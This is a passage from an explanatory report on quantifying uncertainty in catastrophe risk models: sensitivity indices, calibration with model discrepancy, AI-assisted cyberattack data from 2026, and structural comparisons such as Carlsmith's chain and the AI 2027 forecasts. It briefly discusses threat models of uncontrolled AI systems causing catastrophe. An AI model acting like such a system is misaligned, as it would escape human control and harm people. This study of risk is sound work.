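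When Borgonovo applied both measures to a probabilistic risk assessment, they agreed on which inputs mattered least but ranked the most important ones differently. They can also disagree when a model's behaviour changes suddenly. In a model of Australian bushfires, wind affects the speed of the fire only above 5 km/h. Chen and Li (2024) found in *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model* that four indices, including Sobol's and delta, ranked the inputs differently when the average wind speed was near that threshold. An AI risk model in which attacks become possible only above some level of ability could have the same problem.

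### When the inputs are dependent

If every pair of inputs in the example has a correlation of 0.5, the first-order indices for ln(rate) rise to 59% for N, 63% for a and 76% for p. They add up to almost 200%, so they can't be shares of the variance. Each index still gives the reduction in variance that an analyst could expect from learning that input, but learning one input now also reveals something about the other two. The total indices fall to 7%, 9% and 19%, since someone who knows two of the inputs can partly predict the third. The difference between an input's total and first-order indices no longer measures interactions.

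Delta remains well defined when inputs are dependent, which was one of Borgonovo's reasons for proposing it. An input's delta, too, partly reflects what that input tells us about the others.

An analyst who needs shares that add up to 100% can use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The analyst imagines learning the inputs one after another and records how much learning each one reduces the variance. The reduction depends on the order, so the analyst averages it over every possible order. With the correlation of 0.5, the shares are 27% for N, 31% for a and 42% for p.

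### What research would buy

Based on the indices, p appears to be the input to study first when the inputs are independent. Suppose that one study would narrow the 90% interval for p from a factor of 10 either side of the median to a factor of 3, and that a perfect census would instead give the exact value of N. If the medians stay the same, the interval for the rate changes as follows.

| What the analyst learns | 90% interval, per year | Ratio of its ends |
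|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.0004 to 0.23 | 530 |
| N exactly | 0.0006 to 0.17 | 280 |
| a exactly | 0.0007 to 0.15 | 220 |
| p to within a factor of 3 | 0.0009 to 0.11 | 120 |
| N and a exactly | 0.001 to 0.1 | 100 |

An imperfect study of p narrows the interval almost as much as learning both other inputs exactly. But this benefit depends on the stated ranges being accurate. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) notes that Sobol indices can be sensitive to the chosen input distributions even when the relative importance of the inputs is not. Suppose the expert who estimated a is so overconfident that their 90% intervals contain the truth only half the time. After we correct for this, a accounts for 68% of the variance of ln(rate) and p for only 23%, so p would have been the wrong input to study.

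A narrower interval is also worth little if it changes nothing that anyone does. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to require safeguards that cost C per year. If B is the annual loss that they would be expected to prevent, and B(X) is that loss once input X is known, then

value of learning X = E[max(0, B(X) − C)] − max(0, B − C)

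The formula assumes that the regulator wants the lowest expected cost. Suppose each catastrophe costs $100 billion, and the safeguards prevent 70% of catastrophes for $7 billion a year. The mean rate is 0.061 a year, so the safeguards would prevent an expected loss of about $4.3 billion a year, and the regulator would not require them. But there is a 15% chance that p is above 0.0043, in which case they would be worth their cost. Learning p exactly before deciding is therefore worth $1.7 billion for each year that the decision applies. Learning a is worth $1.0 billion, and learning N is worth $0.8 billion. A study that narrows p to within a factor of 3 is worth $1.4 billion, because it might move the median far enough to change the decision.

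If the same safeguards cost only $70 million a year, the regulator would require them anyway. Learning p exactly would then be worth about $0.3 million a year, although the interval for the rate is as wide as before. An analyst should therefore compare the value of each study with its cost. Records of attackers may be cheaper to collect than evidence about their chance of success, so N could be the better input to study even though its index is lower.

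### Two rankings in SaferAI's cyber study

In SaferAI's cyber study, Murray and colleagues calculated delta for the four factors in each of their nine scenarios. Delta suits their model because the factors are dependent, since each draw takes all of them from one expert. They found that no single factor explained the uncertainty in total loss, and concluded that all four contribute similarly. That conclusion needs more support than the finding, because inputs can contribute unequally even when no single one explains the uncertainty, as in the running example, where the delta for p is twice that for N.

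They also used Shapley values, to find out which factors drive the increase in mean risk when attackers use AI. The calculation starts with every factor at its mean without AI, switches the factors one by one to their means with AI, and records how much each switch adds to the logarithm of the expected loss. The factors multiply, so the order makes no difference and each contribution is simply

ln(mean with AI / mean without AI)

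The researchers then divided each contribution by the sum of their absolute values.

The main driver varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per actor. The simulated experts' reasons for this included a higher risk of detection by the police and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks. Some contributions were negative, partly because the simulated experts' narrow ranges lowered the means.

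These Shapley values don't show where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose everyone were certain that AI would quadruple N from 20 to 80 and double the mean of p without making p any less uncertain. The Shapley values would attribute 67% of the increase in mean risk to N and 33% to p, even though N would add no uncertainty to the estimate. A defender deciding which effect of AI to counter could use the Shapley values, but a researcher trying to narrow the interval would need delta or Sobol indices.

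### CovidSim

CovidSim, an epidemic model from Imperial College London, is the best-documented example of a catastrophe simulator examined in this way. It simulates individual people who meet at home, school, university and work. In March 2020, its predictions helped persuade the British government to try to suppress COVID-19 instead of relying on herd immunity. In 2021, researchers in Amsterdam, London and Poznań published an analysis of how uncertainty about the model's parameters affects its predictions.

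The model had 940 parameters. With advice from its developers, the researchers excluded most of the parameters, including many not used to simulate COVID-19, such as those for vaccination. They varied 60 in exploratory runs and kept the 19 that appeared to matter most. They had little basis for favouring particular values, so they gave each of the 19 a uniform distribution. They then ran about 3,000 simulations for each of two policy scenarios.

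Three of the 19 parameters accounted for about half of the variance in predicted deaths under the stricter policy and two-thirds under the looser one. They were the effectiveness of social distancing, the delay before infected people began to isolate, and the latent period, which is the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. The first-order indices of all 19 parameters added up to nearly 80% under the stricter policy and about 90% under the looser one, so interactions mattered much less than they do for the rate in N × a × p.

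The model amplified the uncertainty in its inputs. On average, an input's standard deviation was about 20% of its mean. The standard deviation of predicted deaths was 61% of the mean under the stricter policy, about three times the input average, and 39% under the looser one, about twice the input average. By the same measure, N × a × p amplifies its inputs' uncertainty 3.8 times.

Even so, the predicted ranges matched the observed deaths poorly. The model clearly predicted too few deaths under the stricter policy. Its predictions under the looser policy fitted better, but in both cases the simulated epidemic took off too slowly, probably because the real one had started earlier than the model assumed. The Imperial team had not claimed in March 2020 that its settings would match the deaths of the following months.

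The researchers fixed the basic reproduction number (the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune) at 2.4 in one scenario and 2.6 in the other. Within each scenario, they also fixed the numbers of intensive-care cases at which restrictions began and ended. The results differed greatly between the scenarios, but none of these inputs could appear in the ranking, because an input that doesn't vary has an index of zero, however uncertain its true value is.

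An index ranks only the unknowns the analyst has entered as uncertain inputs. SaferAI's cyber models assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's abilities, so the models' uncertainty doesn't include doubt about whether safeguards will hold. In the running example, p's 54% is its share of the uncertainty from three inputs, none of which covers whether attackers learn from their failures.

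## Checking the model against data and allowing for its errors

The interval of 0.0004 to 0.23 catastrophes per year is valid only if N × a × p equals the true rate when all three inputs are correct. It almost certainly doesn't, partly because the formula ignores attackers' learning. In *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, O'Hagan (2016) argues that besides propagating uncertainty in the inputs, the analyst needs a distribution for the difference between the model's output and the real quantity. According to O'Hagan, applied mathematicians have good tools for propagation but don't account for this difference, while statisticians do, mostly by comparing the model with measurements.

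### The discrepancy equation

Kennedy and O'Hagan relate each measurement to the model by an equation that, in its simplest form, is

observation = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here x stands for conditions that the observer can set or record, such as the year or the type of target, and θ stands for unknown constants, such as p. The model's output is η(x, θ). The discrepancy δ(x) is the amount by which reality differs from that output when θ has its best value, and ε is measurement error. Repeating a measurement many times and averaging the results removes ε but not δ, because δ stays the same under the same conditions.

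The "best" value of a physical parameter θ is its true value in the world. A tuning parameter exists only inside the model, so its best value is whichever makes the model fit the data best. In an AI risk model, the chance that a phishing email works is a physical parameter, while a "capability multiplier" that links a benchmark score to attackers' success is closer to a tuning parameter.

Calibration with this equation has four steps.

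1. The analyst gives θ a prior distribution, which describes what is known about it before seeing the data.
2. The analyst gives δ a prior distribution too, usually a Gaussian process with an average of zero. This assumes that the model is as likely to be too high as too low, and that its errors are similar under similar conditions.
3. A computer tries many values of θ and gives more weight to those that leave a plausible gap between output and data. A gap is plausible if discrepancy and measurement error of the assumed sizes could produce it.
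4. To predict a new case, the computer runs the model at the weighted values of θ and adds the estimated discrepancy.

Without δ, calibration is ordinary curve fitting, and the analyst has to attribute the whole gap to measurement error.

### The simple machine

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, use a deliberately trivial model to show what happens when an analyst leaves out δ. A machine turns effort x into work. The model says that work = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency without losses, and its true value is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, and loses a larger share at higher effort:

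work = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) gives the results of fitting the frictionless model to simulated measurements. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations.

| Number of measurements | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
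| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

With efforts from 0.1 to 4, the 90% interval for β is about 0.51 to 0.61 after 11 measurements and 0.55 to 0.59 after 91. Both intervals exclude the true value, and the second is less than half as wide as the first. Unlimited data would make the analyst certain of a wrong value, 0.565. One entry, 0.656, is close to the true value, but only by chance, because the estimate moves away with more measurements.

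The predictions are wrong as well. At an effort of 6, the real machine does 3.0 units of work. The model, fitted to 91 measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4, predicts 3.3 to 3.5.

Adding a Gaussian process for the discrepancy helps in some ways. The interval for β becomes much wider and no longer narrows around a wrong value, although it still doesn't contain the true value of 0.65. Predictions at an effort of 1.5, inside the range of the data, are correct and improve with more measurements. At an effort of 6, the interval is wide enough to contain the true value, but more measurements at efforts between 0 and 4 don't narrow it, and the predictions get worse at higher efforts.

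Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true β only after adding knowledge about friction that an engineer could have supplied before taking any measurements. They required the discrepancy to be zero and flat at zero effort, and to slope downwards at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5.

O'Hagan's second example is an object in a hot medium that is itself cooling, so the object warms up and then cools. Its true peak temperature is 12.2, at time 2.2. A slightly wrong model, fitted to 91 measurements from the first unit of time, estimates a peak of 19.4 (standard deviation 1.6) at time 5.0. This example is closer to the position of an AI risk modeller, who has data from the early part of a trend and wants to know how bad things will get.

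### Why data can't separate the inputs from the discrepancy

For any value of β, some discrepancy makes the equation fit the real machine perfectly. If β is 0.65, the discrepancy is the loss to friction. If β is 0.5, the discrepancy is positive at low effort, where the machine does more work than the model predicts. The data determine only the sum of the model's prediction and the discrepancy. Statisticians call this a lack of identifiability, and Marmin and Filippone (2018), in *Variational Calibration of Computer Models*, note that commentators raised it in the published discussion of Kennedy and O'Hagan's original paper.

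In the running example, we can multiply the rate by a discrepancy factor D. Taking logarithms turns D into an added term, as in Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation. Suppose we know N × a is 10 attempts per year, and a perfect record shows that the true rate is 0.1 catastrophes per year, ten times the original median. Then p × D must be 0.01, but we can't tell from the record whether attempts succeed more often than we thought (a higher p) or the formula is wrong (a D other than 1).

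| 90% range for D before the data | Median of p after the data | 90% interval for p |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 (no discrepancy) | 0.01 | None: p is exactly 0.01 |
| A factor of 2 either way | 0.008 | 0.004 to 0.016 |
| A factor of 10 either way | 0.003 | 0.0006 to 0.016 |

The data are the same in every row. The differences come entirely from what the analyst believed about D beforehand.

This matters less when only predictions under conditions like those already observed are needed. In *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, Tuo and Wu (2017) accept that the method can give unreasonable parameter values, but prove that its predictions converge on the truth within the region of the experiments as the measurements fill that region. For example, if p is too low and D too high by the same factor, their product is still right.

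Matthew Plumlee proposed a mathematical remedy in 2017. It requires the discrepancy to be orthogonal to the model's gradient, so the discrepancy can't have the shape of a change produced by adjusting θ. For the simple machine, changing β adds a multiple of x to the output, so the discrepancy can't contain any multiple of x. This gives β a unique value, but for efforts from 0.1 to 4 that value is 0.565, which is what ordinary curve fitting gives with unlimited data and is not the true efficiency.

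Measuring several outputs that depend on the same parameters can also help, as Marmin and Filippone report from earlier work. A cyber model could predict attempted break-ins, successful ones and ransom payments together. A value of p that is too high would then have to fit two or three kinds of record instead of one.

### Predicting outside the observed range

Far from the data, a Gaussian process with a mean of zero returns to zero, so the prediction goes back to the model's own output with a wide band around it. Kersting and Kohler describe a related method that estimates a model's errors from experiments and adds them back as a correction. When experiments are few, it also pulls the correction towards zero at extra points without measurements. With no experiments, both methods leave the model's central estimate unchanged.

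In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (November 2026), Li and Xiong tested several methods on mirrors for the machines that print computer chips. Heat makes these mirrors less reflective. A simple model of the process has two unknown physical parameters and ignores complications such as uneven films. Li and Xiong had 100 measurements, which they altered before publication to protect a company's confidential data. They calibrated the model at temperatures up to 400 degrees and predicted reflectance between 400 and 500 degrees.

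| Method | Typical error in reflectance | Measurements inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and O'Hagan | 0.030 | 97.5% |
| Plumlee | 0.023 | 60% |
| Projected calibration (closest overall fit) | 0.113 | 0% |
| Li and Xiong | 0.011 | 100% |

Projected calibration and Plumlee's method both gave narrow distributions for the two parameters. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method gave nearly flat ones, yet its prediction intervals were far more reliable. A narrow distribution after calibration is therefore not evidence that a model will work outside the observed range.

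Li and Xiong's method splits the discrepancy into the part that remains at the true parameter values and the parts that come from using wrong ones. To identify the true values, the analyst has to specify the average value of the remaining part over some region, which is zero by default. In one simulation, their estimate hardly changed when they varied this number. But the average isn't zero for the simple machine, because friction always reduces the work done. Assuming a zero average there would give a β of about 0.57.

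Their result shows that extrapolation can succeed when the model captures the main mechanism and the mechanism continues to operate. They could check their predictions because the hotter measurements already existed. An analyst who calibrates an AI risk model on attacks from 2026 and applies it to the AI systems of 2028 can't make that check before someone has to use the estimate.

### What the attacks of autumn 2026 can test

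AI risk models have more data on cybercrime than on any other area, and a large change in autumn 2026 provides a test for them. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) says that on 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose about eightfold or more.

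The Japanese count looks precise. If breaches were independent, the random error in a count of 830 would be only about 6% either way at the 90% level. But the number of reports is the product of several quantities:

reports = attempts × chance of a breach × share of breaches that victims notice and report

Publicity about AI attacks could lead more firms to check their systems and report what they find. One break-in at a shared supplier could produce hundreds of reports, which would also make the true random error much larger than 6%. An analyst who fits a model to the count without allowing for these effects would repeat the mistake made with the simple machine and get a narrow interval around a wrong value.

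Spitieris and Steinsland (2022), in *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors*, point out that biased data and a faulty model lead to equations of the same form that differ only in interpretation. Suppose a model predicted 415 breach reports and 830 arrived. The analyst should double the forecast of future breaches if the model is wrong, but leave it unchanged if the share of breaches that victims report has doubled. The count fits both explanations equally well, so the analyst needs other evidence, such as an audit of how many breaches go unreported.

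It is also hard to tell how much of the rise in Japanese breaches AI caused. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but nobody has published a count. AI multiplied breaches by about eight if it caused the entire rise, and by about 4.5 if it caused half of it. The British report gives no number to calibrate on.

In the running example, we could learn little about p even from a perfect count of AI-assisted breaches, because p is the chance that an attempt causes a catastrophe, not an ordinary breach. If N × a rose eightfold and p stayed the same, the rate at the medians would rise from 0.01 to 0.08 per year. But if all the additional attempts came from novices with no chance of causing a catastrophe, the average p would fall by a factor of eight and the rate would stay at 0.01.

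The data can still rule some models out. *Chapter 8 Calibration and Sensitivity*, from a textbook on statistical approximations of simulators, mentions history matching, a popular alternative to Kennedy and O'Hagan's approach. The analyst discards inputs whose outputs are implausibly far from the data, even after allowing for discrepancy and measurement error, rather than looking for the best inputs. For example, a model in which nothing changed after the spring would predict about 100 reports in 16 days. To keep it, someone would have to argue that victims became eight times as likely to notice and report a breach.

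The British agency's description also bears on individual inputs. It called the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. That sounds like a rise in attempts per attacker, which was not the main driver of added risk in any of SaferAI's nine scenarios. The agency was describing attacks in general, so its description is a reason to re-examine that input but does not refute the study.

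### Checking the parts of an unprecedented event

When a catastrophe has never happened, an analyst can check only precursors, smaller events and components of the model. Jackson and colleagues list validation among the open problems of AI risk modelling.

Uplift studies can check some of the model's components. Precursors are incidents that got through some of the steps to a catastrophe but not all of them. Suppose an attempt in the running example has to pass three steps, each with a 10% chance, which gives the median p of 0.001. At ten attempts per year, complete records for a decade would typically show about ten attempts that passed the first step, about one that also passed the second, and none that passed all three.

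| Step | Attempts that reach it | Attempts that pass it | 90% interval for its chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 10 | 0.06 to 0.16 |
| Second | 10 | 1 | 0.02 to 0.33 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 0.0015 to 0.77 |

The intervals use the Jeffreys prior, as for the worms. The records give a good estimate for the first step but almost no information about the third. Data from lesser attacks are also least relevant to the last steps of an attack, because that is where defenders would respond differently to a potential catastrophe than to an ordinary crime.

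Smaller events can indicate how often large ones occur if the sizes follow a regular pattern. If losses have a Pareto distribution with tail exponent α, the chance that an attack costing over $1 billion costs over $100 billion is 100^(−α). Suppose 20 attacks costing over $1 billion give an estimate of 1 for α. The 90% interval for α is then about 0.63 to 1.37, and the chance of exceeding $100 billion lies between 1 in 18 and 1 in 540. Sampling error alone produces this 30-fold range, even if the pattern continues at sizes nobody has seen. The interval also does not account for an attack that works differently from the earlier ones, a problem illustrated by the object that cooled sooner than the model predicted.

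### Years without a catastrophe

A run of years without a catastrophe is also evidence, though it is easy to read too much into it. A decade without one has a 90% chance at a constant rate of 0.01 per year and a 99% chance at 0.001, so it hardly distinguishes between the two rates. It is strong evidence against a rate of 0.5, at which the chance of such a decade is less than 1%.

To include this evidence in the running example, the analyst weights each simulated rate by e^(−10 × rate), the probability of no events in ten years at that rate.

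| | Median rate, per year | 90% interval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.01 | 0.0004 to 0.23 | 0.061 |
| After ten quiet years | 0.006 | 0.00035 to 0.065 | 0.016 |

The upper end of the interval falls by more than two-thirds and the mean by almost three-quarters, because the quiet decade makes very high rates implausible. The lower end hardly moves. This is one of the few cases where real data can constrain the mean.

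The calculation assumes that the rate was the same in all ten years, which is hard to believe when AI systems improve every few months. If the rate instead doubled each year, ten quiet years would provide only as much information about the latest year's rate as two quiet years at that rate. If the original distribution describes the latest year's rate, its mean then falls to 0.030 instead of 0.016. Doubling the rate again for the following year brings the mean back to 0.06.

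We also can't tell from a decade without a catastrophe why none happened. Attackers may have been incapable, few of them may have tried, or defenders may have stopped several attempts that nobody made public. These explanations lead to very different forecasts for the next decade.

### Having experts judge the discrepancy

Health economists have a similar problem when they use models to predict the total costs and health effects of a treatment or programme over many years, so that a health service can decide whether to pay for it. In a doctoral thesis, Strong (2012) notes that nobody has observed those totals under each option, which limits any method that relies on data to correct the model's structure.

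Strong, Oakley and Chilcott (2012), in *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models*, propose having people judge the discrepancy instead. Their example is a model of a programme that encourages physical activity. They break the model into sub-calculations and ask experts how far each one might be from the truth if its own inputs were correct. Asking about the error in the final answer would not work, since anyone who knew it could correct the answer. They give each sub-calculation a discrepancy term with a distribution, and propagate these distributions through the model along with those of the ordinary inputs. A sensitivity analysis then shows which discrepancy terms contribute most to the uncertainty, and so which parts of the model to improve first.

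The running example has two sub-calculations. The first, N × a, gives the number of attempts, and the second multiplies that by p to give the number of catastrophes. The first could be wrong because it counts groups separately even if they merge or share tools. Suppose experts are 90% confident that it is right to within a factor of 3 either way. The second ignores learning, and they allow a factor of 7.5 for it at the same confidence level. The two errors combine to a factor of about 10 if they are independent, and to 22.5 if they always go in the same direction.

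We can therefore write

rate = N × a × p × D

and give D a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 and a 90% range of 0.1 to 10.

| | Without D | With D |
|---|---|---|
| Median rate, per year | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 90% interval | 0.0004 to 0.23 | 0.0002 to 0.49 |
| Mean | 0.061 | 0.16 |
| Chance that the rate exceeds 1 per year | 0.8% | 2.6% |

The median stays the same because D is as likely to raise the rate as to lower it. The ends of the interval now differ by a factor of about 2,400 instead of 530, and D accounts for 35% of the variance of ln(rate), the same share as p. Most of D's share comes from the conversion of attempts into catastrophes, so the first improvement to make would be a better model of how attackers learn.

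Setting the median of D at 1 is also a judgement. Omitting learning can only make the formula's rate too low, so experts who think learning is the main omission should put the median above 1. With a median of 2 and a factor of 5 either way, the interval for the rate is 0.0006 to 0.68 and the mean is 0.20.

The experts also have to keep the discrepancy D separate from the inputs. An expert who gave a high value of p because attackers learn has already allowed for learning, and including it in D as well would count it twice. Because D multiplies N × a × p, it can't represent harm that involves no attackers.

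### Who could defend the factor

No measurement can show that the factor should be 10 rather than 3 or 100. The documentation of mogp-emulator, a software package for building emulators, goes further and states that a discrepancy term has no "true" value. The term is a simple stand-in for an extremely complicated difference between model and reality. The documentation recommends deciding which features of that difference matter before trying to assess it.

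Some people can defend part of the factor. An analyst who has used the same sub-calculation to forecast attack counts every quarter can compare past forecasts with what happened. The forecast errors come from wrong inputs as well as wrong structure, so they give a rough upper limit for the first discrepancy term. People who investigate break-ins can say how quickly attackers adapt after a failure, which is relevant to the second term. But nobody has observed enough attempts at an AI-assisted catastrophe to know how a formula for their success goes wrong. The people who built the model know it best, but they have already included everything they thought important, so it makes sense to ask outsiders as well.

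Overconfidence is a greater danger in estimating the formula's error than in estimating its inputs, because there are no test questions about the errors of catastrophe models. Suppose experts say the formula is right to within a factor of 5, but their 90% intervals contain the truth only half the time. Correcting for this widens the factor of 5 to about 50. The median rate is still 0.01 per year, but the mean rises to about 1 per year.

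It is often easier to work out how large the discrepancy factor D has to be before it changes a decision. If a regulator accepts a mean rate of at most 0.1 per year, the example passes without a discrepancy term, at 0.061, but fails once the 90% range for D is wider than a factor of about 5 either way. Anyone who wants to rely on the estimate then has to argue that N × a × p, with correct inputs, is within a factor of 5 of the truth. Other people can examine that argument, and experts don't have to agree on a number for D. The argument would fail in the earlier example, where attackers share what they learn and become ten times as successful.

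## Comparing models built on different assumptions

A discrepancy factor such as D widens the interval around a formula's answer, but the answer still comes from that formula. An analyst who suspects a particular fault can instead build a second model without that fault and compare the results. The two models may differ in which steps they include, the order of the steps, whether an effect feeds back into its own cause, or what they assume will happen if nobody intervenes. Doubt about these choices is called structural uncertainty, which is part of model uncertainty.

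### What comes first, and what happens by default

Carlsmith's model multiplies six conditional probabilities and pays no attention to the order in which catastrophe and its prevention might arrive. In 2023, the contest entrant who had mixed survey respondents' answers revised the model for another essay contest, run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The revision treats the future as a race between three outcomes:

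1. An AI system that humans don't control causes a catastrophe, by the steps in Carlsmith's model.
2. Researchers solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, so completely that this risk falls to zero.
3. Another catastrophe comes first, such as a pandemic, a permanent totalitarian regime or an attack by people who deliberately use AI.

The entrant simulated the race thousands of times, using dates from a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk, and recorded which outcome came first. The entrant kept the probability of each step at its survey mean so that only the model's structure changed. The estimated chance of an out-of-control AI catastrophe was 9.8% without the race and 6.7% with it.

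The median respondent expected a catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution to alignment in 2060. In a model that uses only the medians, alignment is always solved a few years too late. But about 20% of the answers put alignment before catastrophe, so a model that draws individual answers has alignment solved in time in some runs. Total risk falls by less than AI risk does, because much of the difference moves to the other catastrophes. In the revised model, inventing advanced AI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halves the risk. Carlsmith's product can't estimate this effect because it has no input for the date of invention.

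The entrant used fixed probabilities, so neither 9.8% nor 6.7% has an interval, and this case can't show an estimate moving outside its own interval. The entrant didn't present the new model as simply better than Carlsmith's. The new model assumes that alignment is achieved all at once and that researchers lack time, though the real shortage might be money or expertise.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a more radical objection in 2022. In Carlsmith's chain, catastrophe happens only if six things all go wrong. Soares argued that catastrophe could be the default instead, so that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. He didn't give probabilities for the steps, but made-up numbers can show how much the choice between these assumptions matters. Suppose an expert gives each of six steps a 60% chance, and thinks the true figure could be anywhere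 from 40% to 80%.

| Structure | Risk with every step at 40% | At 60% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six things must go wrong for a catastrophe | 0.4% | 4.7% | 26% |
| Six things must go right for survival | 99.6% | 95% | 74% |

The two ranges don't overlap, so an interval calculated from either structure would exclude every answer from the other, even though that interval allows for all six uncertainties at once.

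One chain multiplies the probabilities of the steps that lead to catastrophe, and the other multiplies the probabilities of the things that must go right to avoid it. A person with consistent beliefs would get the same risk from each, because both describe the same catastrophe. To match a risk of 4.7%, the six things that must go right would each need a probability of about 99.2%. People rarely give answers that high, as Carlsmith warned about his own steps. Moderate probabilities multiply to a small number, which gives a low risk in the first chain and a high risk in the second. An analyst can check for this effect by putting both chains to the same experts. If the two risks differ widely, much of the estimate comes from how the analyst asked the question.

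### A forecast that its authors rebuilt

Some risk models take the date of a dangerous AI capability from a simulation of AI progress. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) records changes in the group's forecasts. In 2018, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was about 2070. By the end of 2022 it was 2027, and in January 2026 it was December 2030. New evidence caused many of these changes, but the largest change of 2025 came mainly from a new model structure.

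*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder". This system could do any coding task the company's best engineer does, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human research engineer. The forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. The forecast's simpler model extends the trend in this length. In March 2025, the best public system completed 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the length was doubling every 4.5 months.

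Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed about how long the tasks had to become. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of work, while Lifland's was 10 years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. They were also unsure about the growth curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. Whether the required length matters depends largely on the curve. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, and before any allowance for AI speeding up research, the waiting times are as follows:

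| Task length required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years | 104 months | 41 months |

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months. The system would therefore reach any task length within four years.

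In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym published a long critique centred on this property. Changing the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds still gave a median date of 2035. The critic also objected that the original model treated the 10% as certain, although few numbers affected the result more. Even the "exponential" case grew faster than exponentially, because the simulation added a speed-up from AI-assisted research to every curve.

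The critic then fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points. The curves fit almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite task length and the other gave a task length of a few months. An interval based only on uncertainty in one curve's parameters would have left out the other curve's forecast. With a few more curves and plausible reasons for ignoring some of the data, the critic could forecast that superhuman coders would arrive in less than a year, in ten years or never.

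Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of the corrections and paid the critic $500. They didn't accept that the model should include only what data could test, since that would leave out factors they considered highly relevant. They also defended accelerating growth, saying that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks probably takes less new skill than going from one day to ten. They argued that their model was the least bad available and that publishing it let other people find its faults. The last point seems right, given what the critic found, but it isn't a reason to trust the model's interval. Lifland had already made the 10% uncertain and changed other parts of the model in a revision that May. The revision moved his median from 2027 to 2029 and the upper end of his 80% interval from 2039 to 2052.

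The group replaced the model in December 2025. With every input at its median, the old version had reached a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth accelerated and in September 2028 if it didn't. The new one gave December 2031, between three and five years later. The forecasters broke down the five-year difference roughly like this:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New input values, mostly for the growth in task length | 1 year |
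| Less speed-up from AI before it can automate all coding, partly because research gets harder as it advances | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments included as a limit on research | 1 year |

The second and fourth rows mostly show changes in model structure, though about half of the reduction in AI's early contribution came from correcting a programming mistake. The forecasters judged that better modelling had changed their views more than new data had.

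The rebuilt estimate of December 2031 is still inside both of the original 80% intervals, which were 2025 to 2039 for Lifland and 2025 to 2033 for Jurkovic. Those intervals were wide partly because the original simulation already drew from three growth curves. The new model gave only a 9% chance of a superhuman coder by the old model's median date, so that date falls just outside the new 80% interval. Neither comparison tests the intervals against actual events, because the new date is also a forecast.

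The dates moved earlier again in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation, a slightly weaker milestone, went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. This time the model's structure stayed the same. New AI systems had done better than expected, so both forecasters shortened the doubling time, and Kokotajlo cut the required task length from three years to one.

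Measuring the effect of a structural change requires comparing the same statistic from each model. The AI Futures Project complained that newspapers had compared its old most likely year with the new model's output at median inputs. These two statistics can differ widely when the distribution is skewed.

### Combining structures in one estimate

An analyst can combine several model structures in one simulation. Each run picks a structure at random, using weights the analyst has chosen, and then draws the inputs. Lifland and Jurkovic handle their three growth curves this way.

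In the running example, suppose a second analyst thinks the formula N × a × p lacks a final step, an emergency response that contains nine out of ten successful attempts before they become catastrophes. The rate under the second structure is then a tenth of the original. If each structure has a weight of 50%, the results are:

| | Original formula | With the response | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
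| Median rate, per year | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 90% interval | 0.0004 to 0.23 | 0.00004 to 0.023 | 0.00008 to 0.12 |
| Mean | 0.061 | 0.0061 | 0.034 |

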